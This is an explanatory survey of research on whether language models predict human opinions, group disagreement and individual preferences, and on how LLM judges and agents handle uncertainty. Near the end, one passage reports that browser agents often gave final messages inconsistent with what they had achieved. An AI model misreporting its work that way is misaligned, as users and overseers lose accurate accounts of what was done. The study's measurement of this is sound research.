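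Here error_N is the statistical method's average error after training on N people, and error_LLM is the language model's error without any such training.

The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of people from a large American household survey, including their age, job, education, family and health, and asked it to predict four things about each person. They then trained two statistical methods on samples of increasing size. The ranges in the table cover both methods and show lower limits at 95% confidence.

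| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | At least 590–676 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | At least 41–59 people |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | At least 17–20 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | At least 1 person |

GPT-4 predicted smoking about as accurately as home ownership, but smoking is easier to predict without knowing anything about the individual, because most people don't smoke. GPT-4's knowledge was as useful as hundreds of observations for predicting home ownership, but possibly no use for predicting smoking.

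A method that has seen only one person can do no better than predict that everyone else is the same as that person. This prediction is wrong whenever two randomly chosen people differ. If 13% of people smoke, that happens 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time, which was also GPT-4's error rate.

Gao and colleagues did not measure GPT-4's confidence. If GPT-4 had been calibrated, its average confidence would have been about 76% for home ownership and 77% for smoking. A model can therefore be calibrated with nearly equal confidence on two subjects even when it has far more information about one than the other.

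GPT-4 is now an old model and had only a short description of each person. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5.5. A statistical method that used people's other survey answers needed about 200 participants' answers to a question to match Claude's accuracy when Claude was given the interview, and about 840 when Claude was given both the interview and the survey answers.

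### When people contradict themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often compare a model's accuracy with test-retest agreement. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. A model's accuracy can in principle exceed this figure, even though it may look like an upper limit.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. They pick A twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they repeat their answer 68% of the time. A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is higher because its prediction stays the same, whereas a retest compares two answers that both vary by chance.

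More generally, if someone picks their usual answer with probability p, then

test-retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

best possible accuracy = p

A researcher who took 68% as the limit would wrongly call a model that is 80% confident in A overconfident by 12 points.

Participants in the interview study repeated 88.4% of their yes-or-no answers, and the fine-tuned Qwen model predicted 86.1% of them correctly. How close that is to the highest possible accuracy depends on how the inconsistency is spread across answers. If everyone were equally consistent on every question and answered independently each time, the formula gives p = 0.938, so a perfect model could be right about 94% of the time. If some answers never changed and the rest were coin flips, the limit would be 88.4%.

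Test-retest agreement can also make people look more predictable than they are. Someone might choose at random between two answers the first time, then remember their choice and repeat it. Their agreement would be 100%, although nobody could have predicted the first answer more than half the time. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between answers given two weeks apart, higher than the 0.73 expected from the survey's own reliability estimates. They think memory may be part of the reason. Real changes of mind have the opposite effect, because they lower agreement even if the first answer was easy to predict.

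Dividing a model's accuracy by test-retest agreement can also be misleading. Toubia and colleagues report that their twins reached 88% of the participants' own consistency, but random guessing would have reached 72%. The twins covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and the retest score.

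## Do models expect the right amount of disagreement within a group?

Models usually don't expect the right amount of disagreement within a group. When a language model plays the members of a group one at a time, its simulated people tend to agree with each other more than real people do. When researchers ask for percentages instead, the overall split comes much closer to the real one, but models still exaggerate the differences between groups such as liberals and conservatives.

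A forecast of how a group will divide implies a level of confidence about a member picked at random. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of the nurses at Maria's hospital would refuse a certain job offer, but only 60% would. The forecast implies 95% confidence that a randomly picked nurse would refuse. That prediction would be right 60% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points. A model that predicts too even a split is underconfident.

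### Scoring a predicted split

Suppose 60% of the nurses would refuse, 25% are undecided and 15% would accept. If a model forecasts 95%, 4% and 1%, half the sum of the absolute differences gives its distance from the real split:

½ × (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.04 − 0.25| + |0.01 − 0.15|) = 0.35

A distance is easier to interpret next to that of a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every answer an equal share:

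score = 100 × (1 − distance of the forecast / distance of equal shares)

A perfect forecast scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0.

| Forecast | Refuse | Undecided | Accept | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much agreement | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.35 | −31 |
| Wrong majority | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.35 | −31 |
| Close to the real split | 68% | 20% | 12% | 0.08 | 70 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.27 | 0 |

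The first forecast gets the majority right but does worse than a forecast of equal shares. The second has the same distance, although it predicts exactly the right amount of disagreement and gets only the majority wrong. A large distance therefore does not prove overconfidence.

### How well models predict group answers

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used a score of this kind to compare 45 models on 20 datasets. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with answers from people in more than 130 countries.

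The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a baseline that gives each answer option an equal share. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

Models did best on surveys of attitudes and worse on choices, such as which gamble to take. On questions about manipulating others, conspiracy theories and how funny a joke is, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives each answer an equal share of people. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to behave well makes them worse at representing people who hold disreputable views.

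Extra reasoning did not help, although it often improves calibration on factual questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it reasoned first. Knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics.

SimBench's models date from early 2025 or before. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans. The model's average distance was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a forecast of equal shares, giving a score of about 48. The best SimBench models scored about 60 on other questions from the same survey panel, so this isn't clear evidence of progress. However, most of the Opus forecasts were for specific groups, such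 as Republicans or Protestants, which are usually harder to predict than the whole population.

Other recent comparisons give mixed results. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 50 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. But in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), two of the newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to real users.

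### Instruction tuning and divided questions

Chatbots go through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that makes a model follow requests. Researchers call a model that has not been through it a base model. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ p × ln(p) / ln(k)

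Here p is the share of people who give each answer, and k is the number of possible answers. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people divide evenly among the answers.

Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with a strong consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 75–25 split on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, tuning made the forecasts worse.

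Hu and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two stages of training. A base model learns to predict text by many people, and training penalises it heavily for ruling out something that someone wrote. Later training rewards responses that people rate highly, which encourages the model to concentrate on one good answer.

Hu and colleagues fitted two regressions to separate the benefit of tuning from the harm. In the first, tuning lowered the entropy of a model's forecasts by an estimated 0.11. In the second, which held tuning constant, each unit of entropy added an estimated 15.6 points. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 1.7 points from narrower forecasts. Tuning also had a direct benefit of 6.5 points, which they attribute to better instruction following, so the net gain was 4.7 points.

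This analysis may not isolate the effect of tuning, because the researchers used token probabilities for the base models but asked the tuned models for percentages. When they used token probabilities for the tuned models too, scores fell sharply, often far below zero. Some of the direct benefit may therefore come from the change in method.

The base models' advantage on divided questions may not mean much either. A model that always predicts a nearly even split will do well whenever people are evenly divided. The best ordinary base model scored only 15.9 overall, so these models did not do much better than predicting equal shares for every answer.

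### Exaggerated differences between groups

A model can correctly predict how a whole population splits and still be badly overconfident about the groups within it. Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, and 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives trust banks. A model that predicts 90% for liberals and 10% for conservatives gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is 90% confident about each person and right only 55% of the time. Dawid's stronger test of calibration, which checks forecasts within subsets, would catch this error.

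Eta squared, the variation between groups divided by the total variation, measures how much a group label explains. In this example, politics explains 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the real variation, but 0.40² / 0.25 = 64% of the variation in the model's forecast.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a real case almost as extreme. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across seven political categories, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among Americans and 60% to 69% among the models' answers.

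The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Each model received a person's demographic details and either predicted one answer or gave a probability for every option. The table shows the results for Sonnet.

| Survey and prompt | Right | Error in overall split | Excess variation explained by group |
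|---|---|---|---|
| US, one answer | 56% | 0.082 | 8 points |
| US, percentages | 59% | 0.017 | 10 points |
| World, one answer | 24% | 0.274 | 11 points |
| World, percentages | 28% | 0.037 | 10 points |

The error in the overall split is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last column gives the median amount by which the model exaggerated the share of variation that a group label explains. The banks question is therefore an extreme case, but the models exaggerated group differences on most questions.

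Asking for percentages brought the overall split close to the human one in both surveys, but did little to reduce the exaggeration of group differences. Using a more capable model did not help either, since Sonnet exaggerated these differences more than the smaller Haiku when both gave percentages.

Some of the exaggeration in single answers may come from models giving their best guess rather than from overconfidence, but this can't explain all of it. In the example about banks, a perfectly calibrated model that gave its best guess for each person would answer "yes" for every liberal and "no" for every conservative, so politics would explain 100% of the variation in its answers. But Chen and colleagues say their measure includes the full spread within each group, and it was about as high when Sonnet gave percentages instead of single answers.

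These errors could mislead anyone who uses simulated people to decide which group to target. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet's single answers to find the group with the most extreme view, they picked the wrong group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In the international survey, respondents' views on whether the government should provide for everyone differed by less than 5 points across education levels, but the simulated answers differed by 74.

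SimBench also found that models did worse on specific groups than on whole populations. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, but only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose the questions where groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Demographics and individual answers

Chen and colleagues also found that the models predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table was right 59% of the time and the best model tied with it. A logistic regression on the same information was right 62% of the time. On the international survey, the table was right 39% of the time and the models 17% to 28%.

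The models' probabilities were also slightly worse. Sonnet's Brier score was 0.52 on the US survey, compared with 0.50 for the table, and 0.81 on the international survey, compared with 0.74 for the table. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they can go as high as 2.

The table has an advantage in this comparison because it uses thousands of real answers to the same questions, which a researcher with a new question would not have. But Park and colleagues also found that giving Claude only a person's demographics and politics helped little. Demographics reveal little about most individual opinions, so a calibrated model should usually predict a good deal of disagreement within any demographic group.

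### Simulated people who agree too much

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had answered a Baltimore-area survey in 2025, giving it each person's demographics and earlier answers. They registered its predictions for 22 questions before anyone answered them in the 2026 survey, so the model could not succeed by remembering published results.

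The simulated answers varied less than the real ones, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. In GPT-4.1's simulation, 85% of simulated people said they walked "a few times a week", compared with only 16% of real residents. Every simulated person answered "Never" when asked how often they cycled.

The model was also poor at predicting which questions would divide people. Its ranking of questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking, but its ranking by variance correlated at only 0.31. Random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly on both rankings, so chance differences between respondents don't explain the gap. Fine-tuning on an earlier survey raised the correlation for variance to about 0.44.

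When simulating residents, GPT-4.1 also overestimated how many knew something about a neighbourhood called Homeland. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about it, but 56% said they knew nothing.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the spread of simulated and real answers in four datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the simulated answers on a typical question was 49%, 58% and 63% of the human figure. It was 99% in the fourth, a US political survey from which they used only four questions.

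Whether 49% is too narrow depends on what the answers are for. If they are meant to simulate a real group, they should vary as much as real answers do. But if each is a best guess about one person, they should vary less, because a model that can't predict someone's answer well should guess close to the average. The most accurate guesses have a spread r times that of the human answers, where r is the correlation between the guesses and those answers. In the dataset that gave the 49% figure, r² was 1.8%, so r was about 0.13. By this rough estimate, the guesses varied more than three times as much as their correlation with the real answers justified.

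A wider spread can even come with worse predictions of individuals. In one dataset, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the tuned model captured less of what was distinctive about each person's answers to particular questions.

Narrow spread also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a treatment shifts people's answers by half a point and the standard deviation is 1 point, the effect is 0.5. If simulated answers shift by the same amount but have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the effect is 2.

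In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron to match the averages and spreads in published experiments. Its average error on 25 effects from studies outside its training data was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. So models can learn to produce more realistic disagreement, at least in experiments similar to those they trained on.

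The problem also appears in predictions of what people buy. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions in South Korea. Several models predicted the split between brands well. But every model predicted the number of packs people would buy less accurately than a forecast that ignored the promotion and repeated the overall human distribution. Four models predicted that everyone would buy noodles under every promotion. Asking models to reason first made their predictions match human answers less closely.

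### Describing disagreement without acting it out

A model might produce too little disagreement because it doesn't know how opinions divide within a group, or because it knows but doesn't reproduce the split when it answers as one person at a time. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested for both problems in three open models, using a base and a tuned version of each. In one task, the model stated what percentage of a group would choose each answer. In the other, it answered many times as a member of the group, in its own words, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from the real split.

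| Model | Stated percentages | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The largest tuned model described disagreement better than any other model in the table, but when it simulated individual people, it did far worse than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. The simulated people agreed too much, even though the model's description of the real split was reasonably accurate. The researchers had already increased the randomness of the tuned models' output, but this did not solve the problem.

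Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' simulated answers and about twice their real size in the tuned models' answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model always speaks as a helpful assistant, so when asked to simulate a Republican, it simulates an assistant playing one. A simpler possibility is that tuning makes all of a model's output less varied. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

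A model's stated percentages are the forecast to check for calibration, while its simulated answers become a forecast only when someone counts them. Someone who runs 1,000 simulated interviews and finds 95% agreement could therefore be far more confident than the model's stated percentages justify. The same risk applies to a panel of simulated annotators.

Adding more simulated people doesn't fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found that the match with real groups stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated people, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. They also found that giving models more detail about individuals sometimes improved predictions of each person but made the predicted split across the group less accurate.

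Asking for percentages works better for most chatbots, but small models may not manage the format. The smallest Llama in the study by Chen and colleagues gave unusable replies 85% of the time on the international survey. A model can also give consistent percentages that are wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. The destinations each model rated most likely soon stabilised when the researchers repeated the question. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, so most of those stable forecasts must have been wrong.

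## Do models know when they have misjudged what people want?

Models are often confident even when they have misjudged what people want. When GPT-4-turbo predicted which of two replies people would prefer, it was right 72% of the time, but its average confidence was above 90%. Models' predictions still tend to be more accurate when their confidence is highest, so confidence can help decide which cases to leave to people. AI agents seldom ask users about details missing from their requests, but this isn't always a sign of overconfidence.

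### Judging which reply people prefer

A language model acting as a judge reads a request and two possible replies, then picks the one it predicts people will prefer. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), developers use these choices to rank models and to reward them in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect what other models learn.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared the verdicts of three judges with the majority verdict of human annotators. The table shows the results for replies from chat assistants.

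| Judge | Right | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72% | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 0.293 | 0.306 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.374 | 0.414 |

GPT-4-turbo had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.217, which implies that its average confidence was about 94% if it was overconfident at every level of confidence. Its stated confidence barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). On a second task, choosing the better of two summaries, it was right 76% of the time, with an ECE of 0.196.

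Jung and colleagues contrast these results with earlier reports of good calibration on questions with few possible answers, including the one by Tian and colleagues. None of the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested had an ECE above 0.17 on yes-or-no trivia, so GPT-4-turbo was worse calibrated about preferences than any of those models was about trivia. But these studies used different models and prompts.

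GPT-4 agrees with the human majority about as often as a typical annotator does. A model acting as a judge can therefore be as accurate as a person and still overestimate how many people share its view. To guard against this, researchers who use human annotators collect several judgments on each pair of responses and trust the result only when the annotators mostly agree.

### Simulating several annotators

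Jung and colleagues imitated this practice with a single model. They took five human annotators and collected five examples of each one's verdicts. They showed the judge one annotator's examples, asked it about a new pair of replies, and recorded the probability it gave to each choice. They then did the same with the other four annotators' examples and averaged the probabilities. The reply with the higher average became the verdict, and that average became the confidence:

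confidence = the larger of (1/N) × Σ P_j(A) and (1/N) × Σ P_j(B)

N is the number of simulated annotators, and P_j(A) is the probability that the judge gives to reply A after seeing annotator j's examples. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 98% when asked directly. With examples from five simulated annotators, it might give A 98%, 95%, 90%, 40% and 32%. Its verdict is still A, but its confidence falls to 71%, the average of the five.

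This method cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on chat replies and from 0.196 to 0.039 on summaries. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points, so almost all the improvement came from lower confidence. Mistral 7B's ECE on chat replies fell from 0.374 to 0.075.

However, a control experiment suggests that the judge learned little about the annotators. When the researchers replaced the verdicts in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's ECE on chat replies still fell to 0.113. Random verdicts produced about 85% of the improvement that real ones did on chat replies, and about 75% on summaries. Most of the benefit may come from averaging over varied prompts, or from contradictory examples that lower the model's confidence.

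The studies of group opinion found that simulated people tend to agree with each other too much. This matters less here, because the method can work as long as the simulated annotators disagree more about pairs that divide real people than about other pairs. Researchers can then use real people's verdicts to determine how much confidence is enough.

### A threshold that guarantees agreement

To use the method, researchers first choose how much disagreement with people to accept, such as 10%. The judge then gives verdicts on a set of pairs that people have already labelled, 500 in the main experiment. The researchers start with a high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and gradually lower it. At each threshold, they count how often the judge disagreed with people and calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They keep the last threshold before this bound rises above 10%.

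Suppose the judge was at least 90% confident about 200 of the 500 pairs and got 12 of them wrong. Its observed error rate is 6%, and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. Suppose it was at least 80% confident about 300 pairs and got 27 wrong. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, so a threshold of 80% is too low.

The guarantee for new pairs is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

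where α is the accepted rate of disagreement. The threshold itself depends on which 500 pairs people happened to label, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, 90% in this experiment.

To save money, Jung and colleagues had Mistral 7B judge each pair of summaries first. It passed low-confidence pairs to GPT-3.5, which passed the hardest ones to GPT-4-turbo. With a target of 90% agreement with human judgments, this system gave a verdict on 56% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. When the researchers instead accepted every GPT-4-turbo verdict with at least 90% confidence, they accepted too many, 90% of the pairs, and met the target in only 42% of trials.

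The guarantee is an average over all accepted verdicts. A judge could meet it while judging 95% of ordinary requests correctly but only 60% of requests for jokes. The guarantee also depends on new pairs resembling the labelled ones, so a developer who moves a judge to a new kind of task needs new human verdicts.

Another weakness of the approach is its assumption that people agree with the judge more often as its confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that with GPT-4 as the judge, agreement sometimes fell as confidence rose, even with simulated annotators.

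A test that works down a fixed list of thresholds and stops at the first failure keeps its error rate even if this assumption is false. But a cluster of confident mistakes can make the test stop early, which leaves more pairs for people to judge. Jin and colleagues addressed this problem by training a small neural network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities under many sets of examples. The training penalises the network unless it assigns clearly higher confidence to a verdict that people agreed with than to one they disagreed with. The network ranked verdicts more accurately than the earlier methods and met target agreement levels more often.

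When there are more than two replies, a judge can also narrow them to a shortlist. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the reply people prefer. It picks a single reply only when it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on.

### Do judges notice when people disagree?

Evidence on newer judges is less direct. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and reported gaps between confidence and accuracy. But it used JudgeBench, where the better reply is the objectively correct one. Its results are therefore better evidence of how models judge facts and reasoning than of whether they know what people like.

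A well-calibrated judge of preferences should be less sure when people are divided. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of LLM judges' verdicts with the spread of human ratings and found only weak correlations for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. It found no correlation for complexity or verbosity, so the spread of a judge's verdicts is little help in predicting whether people will disagree about a reply being too long.

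Models did better in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), in which people and models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could say that the answer was hard to tell. The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. The questions were about interpretation rather than taste, so the reasons for disagreement may have been easier to find in the text.

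Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking different people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, but with other judges only 76%. A judge can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always favouring the first reply.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training judges to predict how people's preferences divide instead of a single correct verdict. This rewards a judge for answering 60% when 60% of people prefer a reply, whereas training on only the majority verdict treats a 60–40 split the same as a unanimous choice.

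### Predicting one user's preference

A model that accurately predicts what most people prefer may still be wrong about a particular user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a description of a real person and two responses, and asked which one that person would favour. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of 80 or more as high. The table shows the results for GPT-4. Random guessing would be right half the time.

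| What GPT-4 predicted | Right overall | Predictions with high certainty | Right when certainty was high | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 73% | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| Answers to an opinion survey | 64% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Responses to distressing news articles | 59% | 1% | 4 out of 4 | 59% |

On the first two tasks, GPT-4's predictions were about 20 points more accurate when its certainty was high, so its certainty was useful, but only for a small share of cases. In the high-certainty group on the opinion survey, its average certainty must have been at least 80%, and it was right 80% of the time, so it was slightly overconfident unless nearly all of its ratings were exactly 80. On chatbot replies, its 90% accuracy is compatible with good calibration.

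GPT-3.5 showed no sign of knowing when it had misjudged people's opinions. It gave a high confidence rating to 97% of its predictions on the opinion survey, but only 57% of those predictions were right, so it was overconfident by at least 23 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy to descriptions that leave out relevant details. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, does little to help predict what they like to drink. To test whether GPT-4 could detect this problem, they cut the descriptions down to the least useful feature. On the opinion survey, the number of high-certainty predictions fell from 480 to 10, so GPT-4 did detect that it had too little information. On chatbot replies, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those predictions were still right. GPT-4 was probably relying on one reply being better by almost anyone's standards,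 in which case its certainty was based on what people in general prefer rather than on what this user prefers.

People who read the same descriptions did no better. On 300 survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62% of the time and a majority vote of three people was right 63% of the time. When certainty was high, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the people in 30 of 42. The paper reports this as an advantage for GPT-4, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

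GPT-4 is an old model, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since given fairly accurate probabilities for individuals' survey answers. But more information about a user can mislead a model. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant with a stored note that the user enjoys a lively home full of people. When the user said their cat had been moody and they wanted to buy something, the note made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more probable in the reply, although the note had nothing to do with the cat.

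### Confidence in an action and doubt about the request

An agent acting for a user can fail because the task is hard or because it misunderstood the request. If it gives a single confidence figure and that figure is low, the user can't tell which problem is the reason. The agent can also give a high figure when it has misunderstood the request. For example, an agent asked to buy a shirt may be 95% sure it can buy the blue one it found, without considering whether the user wanted blue.

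In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two figures at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help complete the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if it leaves out critical details. The agent had to ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty was 0.5 or more.

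Five models tried the method on online shopping and on simulated household tasks. Matsnev removed details from half of the requests. A shopping request might lose the words "black" and "leather", for example, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". The measure of success was F1, which combines precision, the share of clarification requests that concerned an incomplete task, with recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked:

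F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Shopping, one figure | Shopping, two figures | Household, one figure | Household, two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The second figure raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. An agent that always asked would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67, so the household score is barely above that baseline and the shopping score is below it. A better test is how often the agents correctly distinguished complete from incomplete requests. With two figures, they did so 68% of the time on household tasks but only 49% of the time on shopping, which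 is no better than chance.

Stronger instructions may also explain part of the improvement. The prompts told all the agents to ask for clarification if the goal was ambiguous. But the prompt that asked for two figures also told agents to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. A fairer test would give the same instructions to agents that report one figure.

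The study did not show that either figure was calibrated. GPT-5.1's action confidence was too high in every test, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the agent rated how likely its next action was to help, but Matsnev compared that rating with whether the whole task succeeded. The study did not check whether, for example, requests with an uncertainty of 0.5 were incomplete more often than those with 0.25.

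Assessing the request also took effort away from the task. Average success across all tests fell from 28.6% with one figure to 27.0% with two. In some failed attempts, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly about what to do.

### How often current agents ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models as agents that operate a web browser. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the users, who included retired people and busy managers. It rewrote each of 74 tasks in the user's words, sometimes leaving out requirements, and answered any questions from the agent. The agent had to find information in 38 tasks and take an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, in the other 36. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question.

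| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked clarifying questions in more than 5% of information tasks, even though users left out the most in those tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all.

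Rewriting the requests cut average task completion from 69% to 44%, but unstated wishes caused only a minority of the losses. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent made a mistake in work the user had asked for. In 17%, it missed only requirements the user never mentioned. In another 11%, it stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the automatic checker wrongly counted this as a failure.

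Agents also failed to report many of their mistakes. In 45% of the information tasks where an agent lost points, its final message was inconsistent with what it had achieved. The figure was 12% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't show whether the agents overlooked the mistakes or noticed them and left them out.

The researchers then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before every task. It completed 43% of the rewritten requests before this change and 42% after. This is weak evidence against asking questions, because 78% of the simulated users' answers in the main experiment added details that were not in the original task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users gave a year for which the website had no data. A real user might have given a more useful answer.

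Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile did not help much either. With the profile, it gave older users shorter answers, apparently treating age as a sign that they wanted less detail. Those answers met fewer of the users' requirements and did not make them more satisfied.

### When a question is worth asking

Being unsure what a user wants is not enough reason for an agent to ask, because a question takes up the user's time and the answer may not change what the agent should do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

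Suppose Maria asks an assistant to draft a reply to her job offer. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants to refuse and a 30% chance that she wants to negotiate. If her answer would settle the matter, the rule reduces to

ask if (1 − p) × loss > cost

where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, the loss is how much worse a wrong draft is than a right one, and the cost is the burden of answering the question. If a right draft is worth 1 and a question costs 0.1, the best choice depends on what happens after a mistake.

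| If the draft is wrong | Loss | Expected loss from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria has no usable reply | 1 | 0.30 | Ask |
| Maria corrects it in a sentence | 0.15 | 0.045 | Act |
| The assistant has already sent it | 3 | 0.90 | Ask |

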